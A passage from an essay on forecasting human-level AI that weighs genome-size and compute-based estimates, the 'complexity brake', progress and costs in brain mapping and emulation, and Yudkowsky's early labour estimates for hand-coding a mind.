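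Yudkowsky didn't think we could learn much about AI from his estimate. He wrote that the software an AI needs is "not even vaguely" analogous to the brain's, and he expected general intelligence to take 15 to 40 separate systems, while the brain seemed to have about a hundred. The 19 megabytes are an estimate of the amount of design that evolution used, and engineers might need less or a great deal more.

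### What a genome leaves out

Kurzweil presented another version of his calculation, saying that the genome compresses to 50 million bytes, that about half of that is for the brain, and that 25 million bytes is about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2010 that a genome cannot produce an adult mind by itself. It also needs an egg cell to read it, a body for the brain to grow in, and years of experience.

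Myers's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* called the premise utterly false. Myers regarded the genome as data and the organism's development as the program that uses it. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. To understand what RHEB does, biologists have to know how it interacts with three other proteins and fits into a larger regulatory pathway. They worked this out by experiment because they couldn't deduce it from the sequence.

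Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) added that a brain does not exist before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, binocular vision needs the use of both eyes to develop, and the language areas need exposure to language.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. Myers still disagreed, arguing in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that the size of a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of what grows from it. Nobody would use the number of transistors in an Intel processor to show how little information it takes to create all the operating systems and games that run on it.

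Myers is right that bytes of DNA don't convert into lines of code. A genome relies heavily on chemistry to build a brain. Programmers don't have that chemistry to rely on, and a program that simulated it could be far larger than the genome. But replicators also rely on their surroundings. A computer virus needs a computer, a bacterium's DNA needs a bacterium, and an assembler would need a supply of the right molecules. Freitas and Merkle left these surroundings out of their replicator figures, so it would be unfair to compare a mind with a replicator by adding them only to the brain's figure.

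Nobody has to design experience, however. Light, gravity and conversation already exist, and a machine can access them through a camera or a library. The 2.2 × 10¹⁸ bits that a brain takes in over a lifetime may make a learning machine slow and expensive to train, but they don't make its design longer. Each pyramidal neuron in the cortex, Myers wrote, is "as unique as a snowflake", and the differences matter, but the genome does not specify them. The builder of a new mind therefore doesn't have to specify them either, but does need rules that produce useful differences. A list of the actual differences is necessary only for emulating a particular person's brain.

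A short specification can still be very hard to find. There are about 2 to the power of 150 million different files of 19 megabytes, and hardly any of them would specify a mind. Minsky's supposed remark about having the bits in the right place applies here too. The genome figures remove one reason for expecting AI to arrive last, that the design of a mind is too big to write down, but they don't show how long it will take to write.

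### Whether evolution's order predicts an engineer's

Freitas and Merkle also supported their forecast with an analogy to evolution, which produced replicators billions of years before human-level intelligence. But natural selection works only on things that copy themselves, so replicators had to come first whether minds were easy or hard to make. The order is therefore no evidence that minds are harder to make than replicators. Engineers don't have this restriction, because they make computers in factories and the computers don't have to reproduce.

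The length of the gap isn't a good measure either, since most of it passed before single cells had evolved into animals. Kurzweil told Lanier that evolution had sped up, with the first steps taking billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. If so, human intelligence evolved quickly once there were large-brained apes. This could mean that intelligence is a modest addition to an animal brain, or that the animal brain was the hard part, but neither possibility is evidence about assemblers.

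Evolution and engineering have also produced other things in quite different orders. Lanier remarked that evolution "missed the wheel". Kurzweil answered that some proteins have wheel-like structures, and that evolution made plenty of wheels indirectly, by creating a species that builds them. So evolution produced the cartwheel only through human intelligence, while engineers had it thousands of years before they had a computer. Chess also came very late in evolution, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov with about 10¹² operations a second when nobody had built a molecular assembler.

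### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a reason for expecting AI late that doesn't rely on counting bits. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They thought it would slow brain research too much for Kurzweil's singularity to arrive on his schedule, because nobody could write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

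A passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake* contrasts the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. According to the passage, evolution and environment have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, and scientists find more variation the closer they look.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of them to succeed by 2045. He argued that even a good scan of a brain is no use without knowing how the scanned parts behave, and that AI research from scratch runs into its own complexity brake. AI Impacts thought the argument had little support. If we know only that progress is slow and much work remains, we can't tell whether that work will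 be finished by a particular date.

Kurzweil's genome argument answers part of this. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and 19 megabytes is about one bit for every 650,000 of them. Evolution must therefore have refined rules that apply over and over, rather than each connection separately, and development and experience must have determined the rest. Kurzweil went further and stressed how repetitive the result is. He said the cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. Skepticblog objected that each repetition connects to the rest of the brain in its own way, and that the visual cortex, with its fairly regular grid, is the easiest region to work out and no guide to the others.

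The genome argument does not rebut the claim that the science itself gets harder. Skepticblog made this point more precisely than Allen and Greaves did. Decoding the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as decoding the first, so faster machines finished the job early. In speech recognition, each small gain in accuracy seemed to take many times more work than the one before, which cancelled the benefit of faster machines. But a field can also seem stuck because its hardware is inadequate. Dettmers noted in a 2015 comparison of the brain with deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial neural networks) that sound ideas from the 1990s had been impractical until researchers could run them on graphics processors, after which progress was rapid.

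Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disputed the premise that matching the brain requires understanding it, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Deep learning has since undermined the premise in another way, because AI has advanced even though neuroscience may have been as slow as Allen and Greaves expected. Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 mainly to computing power from giant data centres, multiplied by better algorithms.

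The complexity brake also only partly supports the expected order, because it should delay mature biotechnology as well as AI. Mature biotechnology needs a deep understanding of living cells. Allen and Greaves named cancer research as another field where progress is irregular, and Kling extended the brake to every disease that combines genetic and environmental causes. Assemblers would be delayed least, since their designers could choose parts that are easy to understand. If the brake is real, nanotechnology should arrive first, with biotechnology and AI both some way behind.

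### Forecasts from operations per second

The most popular way to turn the brain's complexity into a date is to estimate when computers will match its processing power, as Moravec and Bostrom did in 1998. Moravec had also done this in 1988, when he extrapolated from the retina to about 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain and expected supercomputers to reach that figure by about 2010. Supercomputers did reach it by then, but human-level AI had not arrived. Kurzweil allowed more time for software, expecting a thousand dollars to buy the necessary hardware by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030.

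Dettmers thought Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's complexity was far too low. Kurzweil had multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the firing rate, which left out the processing in a neuron's branches and among the proteins inside it. Dettmers used the same method but counted some of this processing, and also expected slower growth in computing than Kurzweil did. Dettmers concluded that a singularity was unlikely in this century, which put the two forecasts at least 55 years apart.

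Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether in 2021. He argued that the computing power an AI needs depends on how much its builders know about making one, that nobody knew how the two were related, and that a good enough designer could build a mind that used fewer operations than a brain. He had given one reason in his 2001 post, suggesting that the brain does so much in parallel because it has to finish each task within a handful of sequential steps. A computer can carry out billions of steps in a row, so it may not need all that duplicated work.

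In 2021 he criticized "biological anchors", a forecast that Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had published the year before. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to *train* a human-level AI, whereas Moravec had asked how much it would take to run one, which is far less. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the middle of Freitas and Merkle's range, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. OpenAI used roughly as many to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, which was nowhere near human level.

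According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra made five guesses at the training requirement. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another counted the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history, treating all but those of nematode worms as negligible. She took a weighted average of the guesses and projected that "effective compute", the amount of computing available multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it, would reach that level in the 2050s.

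By 2026, Alexander thought that date was about twenty years too late, mainly because of one parameter, the rate at which better algorithms make training more efficient. Cotra had expected a gain of about 30% a year, but the real gain was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers catching up with a 2012 program called AlexNet, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains. She had also written that she'd spent less time on this parameter than on any other. Overall, she had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

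The brain estimates mattered surprisingly little. Alexander found that the highest and lowest guesses cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, pointing out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, improved it by discarding the biological anchors and using his own estimates of the compute required.

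A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less charitable explanation for the late date, that social pressure had largely decided the answer in advance and Cotra would have adjusted some other parameter if this one had come out higher. Alexander replied that she had little choice, because she had used the only real study of algorithmic progress available at the time. The commenter answered that she did have some choice, since her own later revision shortened the forecast by changing other things. The published numbers are not enough to determine whether social pressure affected the forecast.

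Yudkowsky's objection was half right. Alexander found no sign of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had expected to make such calculations obsolete, and progress had been smooth enough to measure. But the computing needed for a given result fell about threefold a year as researchers learned more, so it did depend on knowledge, as Yudkowsky had objected. He had also been right to expect AI well before the 2050s.

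### From complexity to a date

The arithmetic of steady doubling, which turned a thousandfold error about the brain into a delay of only 15 years, works for effective compute too. If effective compute multiplies by g each year, then:

years to wait = log(amount required ÷ amount available) ÷ log(g)

The expected date of human-level AI depends much more on the rate of progress than on the complexity of the brain. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Progress of 3.6-fold a year would cover that in about 22 years, and 10.7-fold a year in about 12. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster. Even the widest range that Freitas and Merkle gave for human-equivalent computing, from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second, moves it by only nine years at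 the slower rate and five at the faster.

Nobody can do the same calculation for assemblers with Freitas and Merkle's figures, which measure storage and processing. The obstacle to building assemblers was making molecular parts and putting them in the right places. Their upper limit of 10¹² bits is 125 gigabytes, which fitted on an ordinary hard disk in 2004, and a home computer of that year could perform more than 10⁹ operations a second. If storage and processing had been the obstacle, engineers could have started building replicators straight away. So even if the comparison is correct about which system handles more information, it doesn't show which one engineers will build first.

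Complexity does constrain the order in a few special cases. A replicator that contains a human-level AI can't arrive before human-level AI does. Emulating a particular brain requires a record of that brain's contents, however small the genome is, so the estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits is a reasonable first guess at the storage needed. Whether anyone can collect that data without nanotechnology depends on the instruments available.

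## Copying a brain and whether it needs nanotechnology

### Copying without understanding thought

Copying a brain looked like the safe route to AI because the original already works, and engineers would only have to copy it accurately enough. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected molecular machines about the size of viruses to study the brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Engineers would then build artificial neurons and connect them in the same pattern. He compared this to photocopying a page, which doesn't require understanding the text, and thought the copy would work if engineers got all the parts and connections right.

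Anyone copying a brain would still need to know how a neuron behaves. Drexler thought neurons were simple enough to imitate, and his case for copying depends heavily on this assumption. He pointed out that biologists had already learned a lot about neurons without molecular tools.

Copying a brain takes four steps, and nanotechnology was expected to help with all of them. The list below combines the ideas of several writers.

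1. Scan the brain in enough detail to record every neuron and synapse. This was a job for Drexler's disassembler.
2. Interpret the scan by working out which pieces of tissue belong to which neuron, and where neurons meet. A disassembler would identify molecules as it removed them, so the scan would also show what kind of synapse each one was.
3. Model the parts by finding out how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Molecular probes inside living cells would take the measurements.
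4. Run the model, either on nanocomputers or on artificial neurons built by assemblers.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil proposed scanning the brain from the inside. Billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries, record nearby neurons and transmit the data. The person would survive, and the nanobots could record neurons at work, whereas a disassembler could scan only dead tissue. Kurzweil mainly wanted the scans so that AI researchers could learn the brain's methods and reuse them, so he was less interested than Drexler in copying a brain without understanding it.

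### The July 2000 debate

In July 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would remove human limits such as ageing, argued about whether copying a brain needed nanotechnology. Fabulich had said that it almost certainly did. Hanson disagreed in a message that Bradbury quoted, because he thought it depended on how much detail about neurons and synapses a copy required. He also argued that the first scan might be worth billions of dollars, since its owner could make and sell any number of copies. Biologists had read the human genome without advanced nanotechnology because a single genome was valuable enough to pay for.

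Another member, David Blenkinsop, couldn't see how anyone would get detailed information about a quadrillion synapses by ordinary means. He pictured a patient with many chemical pipettes sticking out of his skull.

Bradbury replied that the patient could be dead, since his method was to slice up the brain and image it. He called the result a "copyload" rather than an upload. But he noted that the strength of a synapse might depend on the type and density of its neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across it, and slicing alone would not reveal those. If so, researchers would have to apply large numbers of antibodies or similar molecules that stick to particular targets. Bradbury thought this was probably beyond the technology of 2000 but might be feasible in about ten years, though slow and very expensive.

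He preferred a gradual upload lasting many years, which would involve monitoring a living brain in real time. He thought that would take either very advanced biotechnology or medical nanotechnology.

Discussion on the list then turned to running the copy. Hal Finney recalled a calculation by Brown that a low-level simulation of neurons would need more computing power than anyone could have without nanotechnology. Hanson answered that researchers would need to simulate everything in great detail only until they learned which details mattered, and could then drop most of the detail. Brown agreed, but expected this learning to take several decades with extensions of existing techniques. He therefore thought simple nanotechnology would come first, even though copying didn't strictly require it. Hanson accepted that learning how the parts worked might take a while, but thought simplifying the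 model afterwards would be much quicker. He saw nanotechnology as a gradual improvement in manufacturing, so he didn't think the details of its progress mattered much here.

Hanson also thought "sentient AI" was very unlikely to arrive before uploads because it was "a vastly harder problem".

### Bradbury's storage sum

Bradbury also estimated how much storage a map of the brain would need. He assumed 60 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. For every connection he allowed 40 bits to identify the neuron sending the signal, 40 bits for the neuron receiving it, and 4 bits for the strength:

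60 billion × 1,000 = 6 × 10¹³ connections

6 × 10¹³ × 84 bits ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 630 terabytes

He gave the answer as 5 terabytes, probably because he took the 5 from 5 × 10¹⁵ bits and attached the wrong unit. He expected disk capacity to double every year, so that the map would fit on a single drive by 2007. Correcting the error of about 126-fold, or about seven doublings, would have moved his date only to 2014.

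The calculation also overstates the storage needed, because it repeats the sender's address for each of its thousand connections. Listing each sender once would nearly halve the total, to about 330 terabytes. But Bradbury assumed too small a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. At 84 bits per synapse, these would need between 1,000 and 10,500 terabytes, well within the capacity of a data centre.

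The images from which researchers make the map are much harder to store. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a whole human brain, at a resolution of 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the images would take up over three million times as much space as Bradbury's corrected map, and between an eighth and a sixth of all the digital storage estimated to exist in 2025. Existing compression methods can shrink such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing, which would reduce the total to 16 to 22 million terabytes.

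### What researchers have mapped

Nearly all the detailed brain maps so far have come from what is essentially Bradbury's method. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Some microscopes instead photograph the surface of a block of tissue, shave off a layer, and repeat. Software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron through them, and people then correct the errors, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

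When Drexler's book appeared, biologists had already mapped the nervous system of one very small animal. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. They had tried using a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it couldn't handle the work, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. The project took 15 years, and the map combined parts of several worms.

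The next adult animal was the fruit fly, whose brain has several hundred times as many neurons. In 2018, people still needed about 11 hours to trace one fly neuron. Software then took over most of the tracing, and the FlyWire project finished mapping a whole female brain in 2024 with 33 person-years of proofreading. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* maps the brain of a single male together with its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

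Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for the main projects:

| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | about 300 | about 5,000 | Complete |
| Fruit fly, whole brain (2024) | about 140,000 | over 50 million | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva, whole brain | about 100,000 | not yet final | Software has traced it, proofreading continues |
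| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ (2024) | about 16,000 cells | 150 million | 104 cells proofread in the original release |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has almost as many neurons as a fly's whole brain, but it is much harder to proofread because mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Correcting the local part of a single axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, takes about 40 hours for one common type of cell. Unusually, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse before they sliced its brain, so they can compare what a neuron did with how it was connected. The mouse sample is only about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain.

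### What a larger map would cost

Mapping the worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total for a human brain to $86 billion.

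Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* is a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain by electron microscopy. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, its 2023 estimates were $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping tools, said in 2024 that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of such projects.

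Schons now thinks researchers could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, because of three recent advances. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells and enlarges the tissue up to twenty times, so they can trace neurons with an ordinary light microscope. E11 Bio makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes, so software can match two pieces of the same neuron even when part of it is missing. Google's PATHFINDER uses AI to find and correct tracing errors.

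His figure of $100 million is plausible for the proofreading but looks low for the whole project. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading one would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of a person's time, they would cost about $74 million at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders. That leaves $26 million for everything else, about a tenth of what Wellcome allowed for electron microscopy alone. Light microscopes are much cheaper, but nobody has used them to map an entire mammalian brain at the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

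Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, would take about four years to photograph a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so photographing it in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. Halving the resolution to 20 nanometres, about the coarsest that still shows synapses properly, reduces the number to 6,000. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues compare the facilities required to semiconductor factories.

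### Why a map is not yet a working model

Biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't simulate the whole worm. One of the best attempts, BAAIWorm from 2024, models 136 neurons in a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. The obstacle has been a lack of data on how the neurons behave, not a lack of computing power. Schons points out that a single 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

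A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. To run a model of the brain, builders must also know how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits, how quickly a neuron recovers after firing, and how these properties change with experience. Electron microscope images show little of this information because they record shapes much better than types of molecule.

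Some signals don't travel through synapses. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths that the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, a large class of these chemicals, and no simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them.

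The fly gives a better idea of how much wiring alone can explain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons in a fly's brain. Each model neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total crossed a threshold, and the researchers fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. But its neurons didn't fire until the researchers stimulated them, so it had none of the background activity of a living brain.

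Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, took this further by connecting a brain and nerve cord to a simulated body. They used 172,433 neurons from one female fly, kept Shiu's settings and did no training. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the leg neurons into steps. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type that each neuron had, it reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%. So this behaviour depends heavily on the fly's particular wiring and on feedback from its senses. The rule for the legs also contributed, though, since it turned any activity in the leg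 neurons into forward walking.

The failures in the same study show what the map lacks. Only seven of the 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew passed all the tests. The neuron that triggers an escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand. In a real fly, much of this signal passes through an electrical junction, which the connectome doesn't include. Smells activated 68% of the cells in one memory area, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, until the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. The software that predicts neurotransmitters from the images had also labelled an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory. Two steering neurons would have turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

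Researchers can fix each of these fairly specific faults once they know about it. They noticed these because biologists have studied the fly for decades and knew what each pathway should do. Nobody knows as much about most pathways in a human brain, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

Other fly models from 2026 also had to add something to the wiring. *The cyborg fly* (2026) found that reflexes survived when engineered actuators moved the body, but coordination needed stand-ins. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network, then trained it to control a simulated body. Training can make up for missing biology, so the trained network's success is weaker evidence that the wiring itself produces the behaviour.

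### Recording living brains

The obvious way to fill these gaps is to record what every neuron does in a living animal and adjust the model until it matches. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any species. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, too slowly to catch individual signals, and about half of the worm's neurons. The worm is surprisingly hard to record because it bends and swings its head so much that software loses track of the cells.

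The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago. The most recorded at once in mice is about a million. But light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can only see individual neurons in roughly the outermost millimetre, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable technology to record a whole mouse brain, except possibly neural dust, a speculative system of tiny sensors scattered through the tissue. Kurzweil wanted nanobots for a similar purpose.

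Even a complete recording of a brain's activity might not show which model of the brain is correct, because models with quite different settings for their neurons and synapses can produce the same activity. Researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. This is practical in worms and flies, where researchers can make chosen neurons respond to light, but not in people.

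The plan Zanichelli and colleagues recommend would not require recording large brains completely. Researchers would first collect complete data on small animals, including wiring, molecules and activity, from the same individuals. They would use these data to learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, and could then apply the predictions to a dead mouse or human brain. Expansion microscopy suits this plan because researchers can attach antibodies to particular proteins in the swollen tissue, and have shown more than 20 different proteins in one sample. This is much the same solution Bradbury sketched in 2000, although it took longer than the ten years he allowed. It is still unknown whether the predictions will be good enough for a working copy.

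### Is copying slow?

The evidence so far strongly suggests that copying brains is slow. It took 38 years to get from a map of the worm's 300 neurons to one of the fly's 140,000, a doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, a mouse brain, with 500 times as many neurons as the fly's, would take almost another 40 years, and a human brain over 80. However, two finished maps are too few to establish a trend, and the recent fall in costs suggests that the next stage will go faster. Schons, who works on brain emulation and would like it to succeed, thinks many people alive today will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. Even he doesn't expect it in the next few years.

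Some of the delay comes from lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so we can't infer from the slow progress how long a well-funded project would take. Hanson expected the profits from copies to attract billions of dollars for the first scan, but investors have had little reason to pay for a scan that nobody can turn into a working mind.

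### Does copying need nanotechnology?

Scanning a brain has not required nanotechnology so far. Researchers have mapped whole fly brains with diamond knives, ion beams, electron microscopes and a lot of software. These tools work at the scale of nanometres, but none of them is molecular nanotechnology. The obstacles to mapping a human brain are the size and cost of the task. Molecular assemblers could help with both, as could using several thousand more microscopes.

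Running a copy doesn't seem to need nanotechnology either, provided that fairly simple model neurons are good enough. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip. A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, roughly 100 times slower than real time. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one, so the simulation wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. But it shows that ordinary chips can handle a network of that size. The main difficulty is moving data in and out of memory fast enough. If a faithful copy required simulating the molecules inside every neuron, Brown's worry about computing power would apply again.

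The step in copying a brain most likely to need nanotechnology is the third, measuring living neurons. Researchers may need something like neural dust or Kurzweil's nanobots to record a whole human brain, unless they can learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from dead tissue. Nobody has yet produced a faithful copy of any brain, even a worm's, so we can't rule out a need for nanotechnology.

The evidence that copying a brain depends on nanotechnology is therefore much weaker than it looked in 1986. Even if copying is slow, it wouldn't necessarily come last, because nanotechnology could be slower still. Copying also turned out to be less certain to succeed than Drexler thought. Engineers didn't have to work out the science of thought, but they ran into unsolved scientific questions about neurons.

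The difficulty of copying a brain delays human-level AI only if the AI has to be a copy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as an alternative route with its own bottlenecks, separate from progress in machine learning. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could arrive early enough to reduce the risks from AI built in other ways. In 2000, Hanson expected emulations to arrive before those other kinds of AI.

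## Building a mind by programming or by training

### The hand-coding premise

The obvious way to build AI without copying a brain was to write a program. The hand-coding premise is that people must write down every skill and fact the mind needs, so the labour grows with the mind's complexity. The labour may even grow faster than the complexity, because each new piece has to work with the pieces already there.

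Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 assumed that a seed AI would take a huge amount of original programming. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles would be enough if researchers added a lot of hardware or knowledge. He thought earlier researchers had believed in such shortcuts because they had small teams and feeble computers, and so had no other hope of success. He expected that a project working alone would use up its money debugging a few simple algorithms and building basic tools.

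He proposed that volunteers develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can read, use and improve. He argued that a brilliant new idea attracts more programmers to an open project, whereas it costs a closed project money. Companies would then write modules for particular subjects. A module for cash flow, for example, would represent payments and detect simple facts about them, while the core supplied general skills such as planning and finding causes. He compared the core to the protocols behind the World Wide Web, and the modules to the Web's content, which people all over the world had written.

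Companies would have a reason to join because the AI's first job would be to help programmers. People have a visual cortex for seeing but nothing similar for reading code, so he compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture one pixel at a time. He wrote that information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software much cheaper could support a whole industry.

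His staffing figures don't quite fit his claim that a mind was too complex for any one project. He expected the Singularity Institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought an organisation of that size could probably build a mind if it had unlimited time, and that the industry was needed mainly to finish the work before nanotechnology arrived.

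### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In the note he added after July 2000, Yudkowsky dropped the open-source method, said the AI industry might be unnecessary, and cut the timetable from fourteen steps to three stages of a seed AI. He attributed these changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI and referred readers to the second version of his design paper. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described the paper as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence, including one that can understand and rewrite its own code.

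He didn't explain in the note how this would save labour, but he probably reasoned that a self-improving program could produce some of the modules that companies were supposed to write. A small team would then only have to get it started.

So he changed his mind because of a theory, without having seen a working program. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, never built a seed AI, so his lower estimate remains untested.

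### Pricing a mind in function points

In April 2001, Yudkowsky estimated in function points how much programming a mind would take. Function points measure the size of a software project by what the program does rather than by its lines of code. Jones (2000), in *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers*, lists what is counted, such as inputs, outputs and files.

Yudkowsky started from the anatomy of the cerebral cortex, which has about 104 areas with roughly six maps in each. A map is a patch of cortex that seems to perform one stage of processing. He treated each of the roughly 600 maps as a subproject and guessed that each contained 40 working parts. He counted each part as one function point, for a total of about 25,000.

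Turning that into labour requires a rate of work. A James Madison University lecture uses 5 function points per person-month as a teaching example. At that rate:

25,000 ÷ 5 = 5,000 person-months ≈ 417 person-years

Large projects may be less productive than this. Capers Jones, a specialist in measuring software projects, published rules of thumb that appear in lecture slides from the University of Zurich. One rule estimates the schedule in months by raising the number of function points to the power 0.4. Another estimates the staff by dividing the function points by 150. Together they imply:

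function points per person-month = 150 ÷ (function points)^0.4

The slides put Microsoft Word at about 5,000 function points. By the rules, it would take 33 people 30 months to write, or about 84 person-years, at 5 function points per person-month. A program five times as large, with 25,000 function points, would take 167 people 57 months. That is about 800 person-years, nine and a half times the labour for Word, at only 2.6 function points per person-month.

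These figures are very rough. Jones, in *Estimating Software Costs*, calls such rules far from the most accurate way to estimate. In his averages from 2000, a project of 10,000 function points takes about 50 months, while the rule gives 40.

Some evidence also suggests that larger projects are more productive. *Analysis Function Point Trends*, from the software-measurement company QSM, reports that function points per person-month rose with a project's size but fell as its total labour rose. Part of that fall occurs because a project that goes badly uses more labour for the same result. QSM also notes that the efficient large projects in its data had all been completed. More than three-quarters of the projects took 50 person-months or less, so the data are a poor guide to a project that would take thousands.

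At the $10,000 per person-month that QSM uses, 417 person-years would cost about $50 million and 800 would cost about $96 million. A large software company could have paid even the higher amount in 2001, so if Yudkowsky's count was right, writing a mind by hand would have been a big project but wouldn't have needed a whole industry.

However, his estimate applied only "*if* you know *exactly* what you're doing", and nobody did. Software projects often struggle even when their clients have a fair idea of what they want. According to Jones, 48% of projects of 10,000 function points are cancelled, as are 65% of those ten times larger. The requirements for systems software typically grow by 2% a month during design and coding, or about 70% over three years. A team building a mind would have had to discover most of the requirements along the way.

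Yudkowsky's warning that an AI's software need not resemble the brain's also applies to the labour estimate. He expected the AI to have 50 to 200 subprojects instead of 600, and thought the brain offered little guidance on how big each would be. The figure of 417 person-years is therefore best read as an estimate for one hypothetical design.

### Cyc as a test of hand-coding

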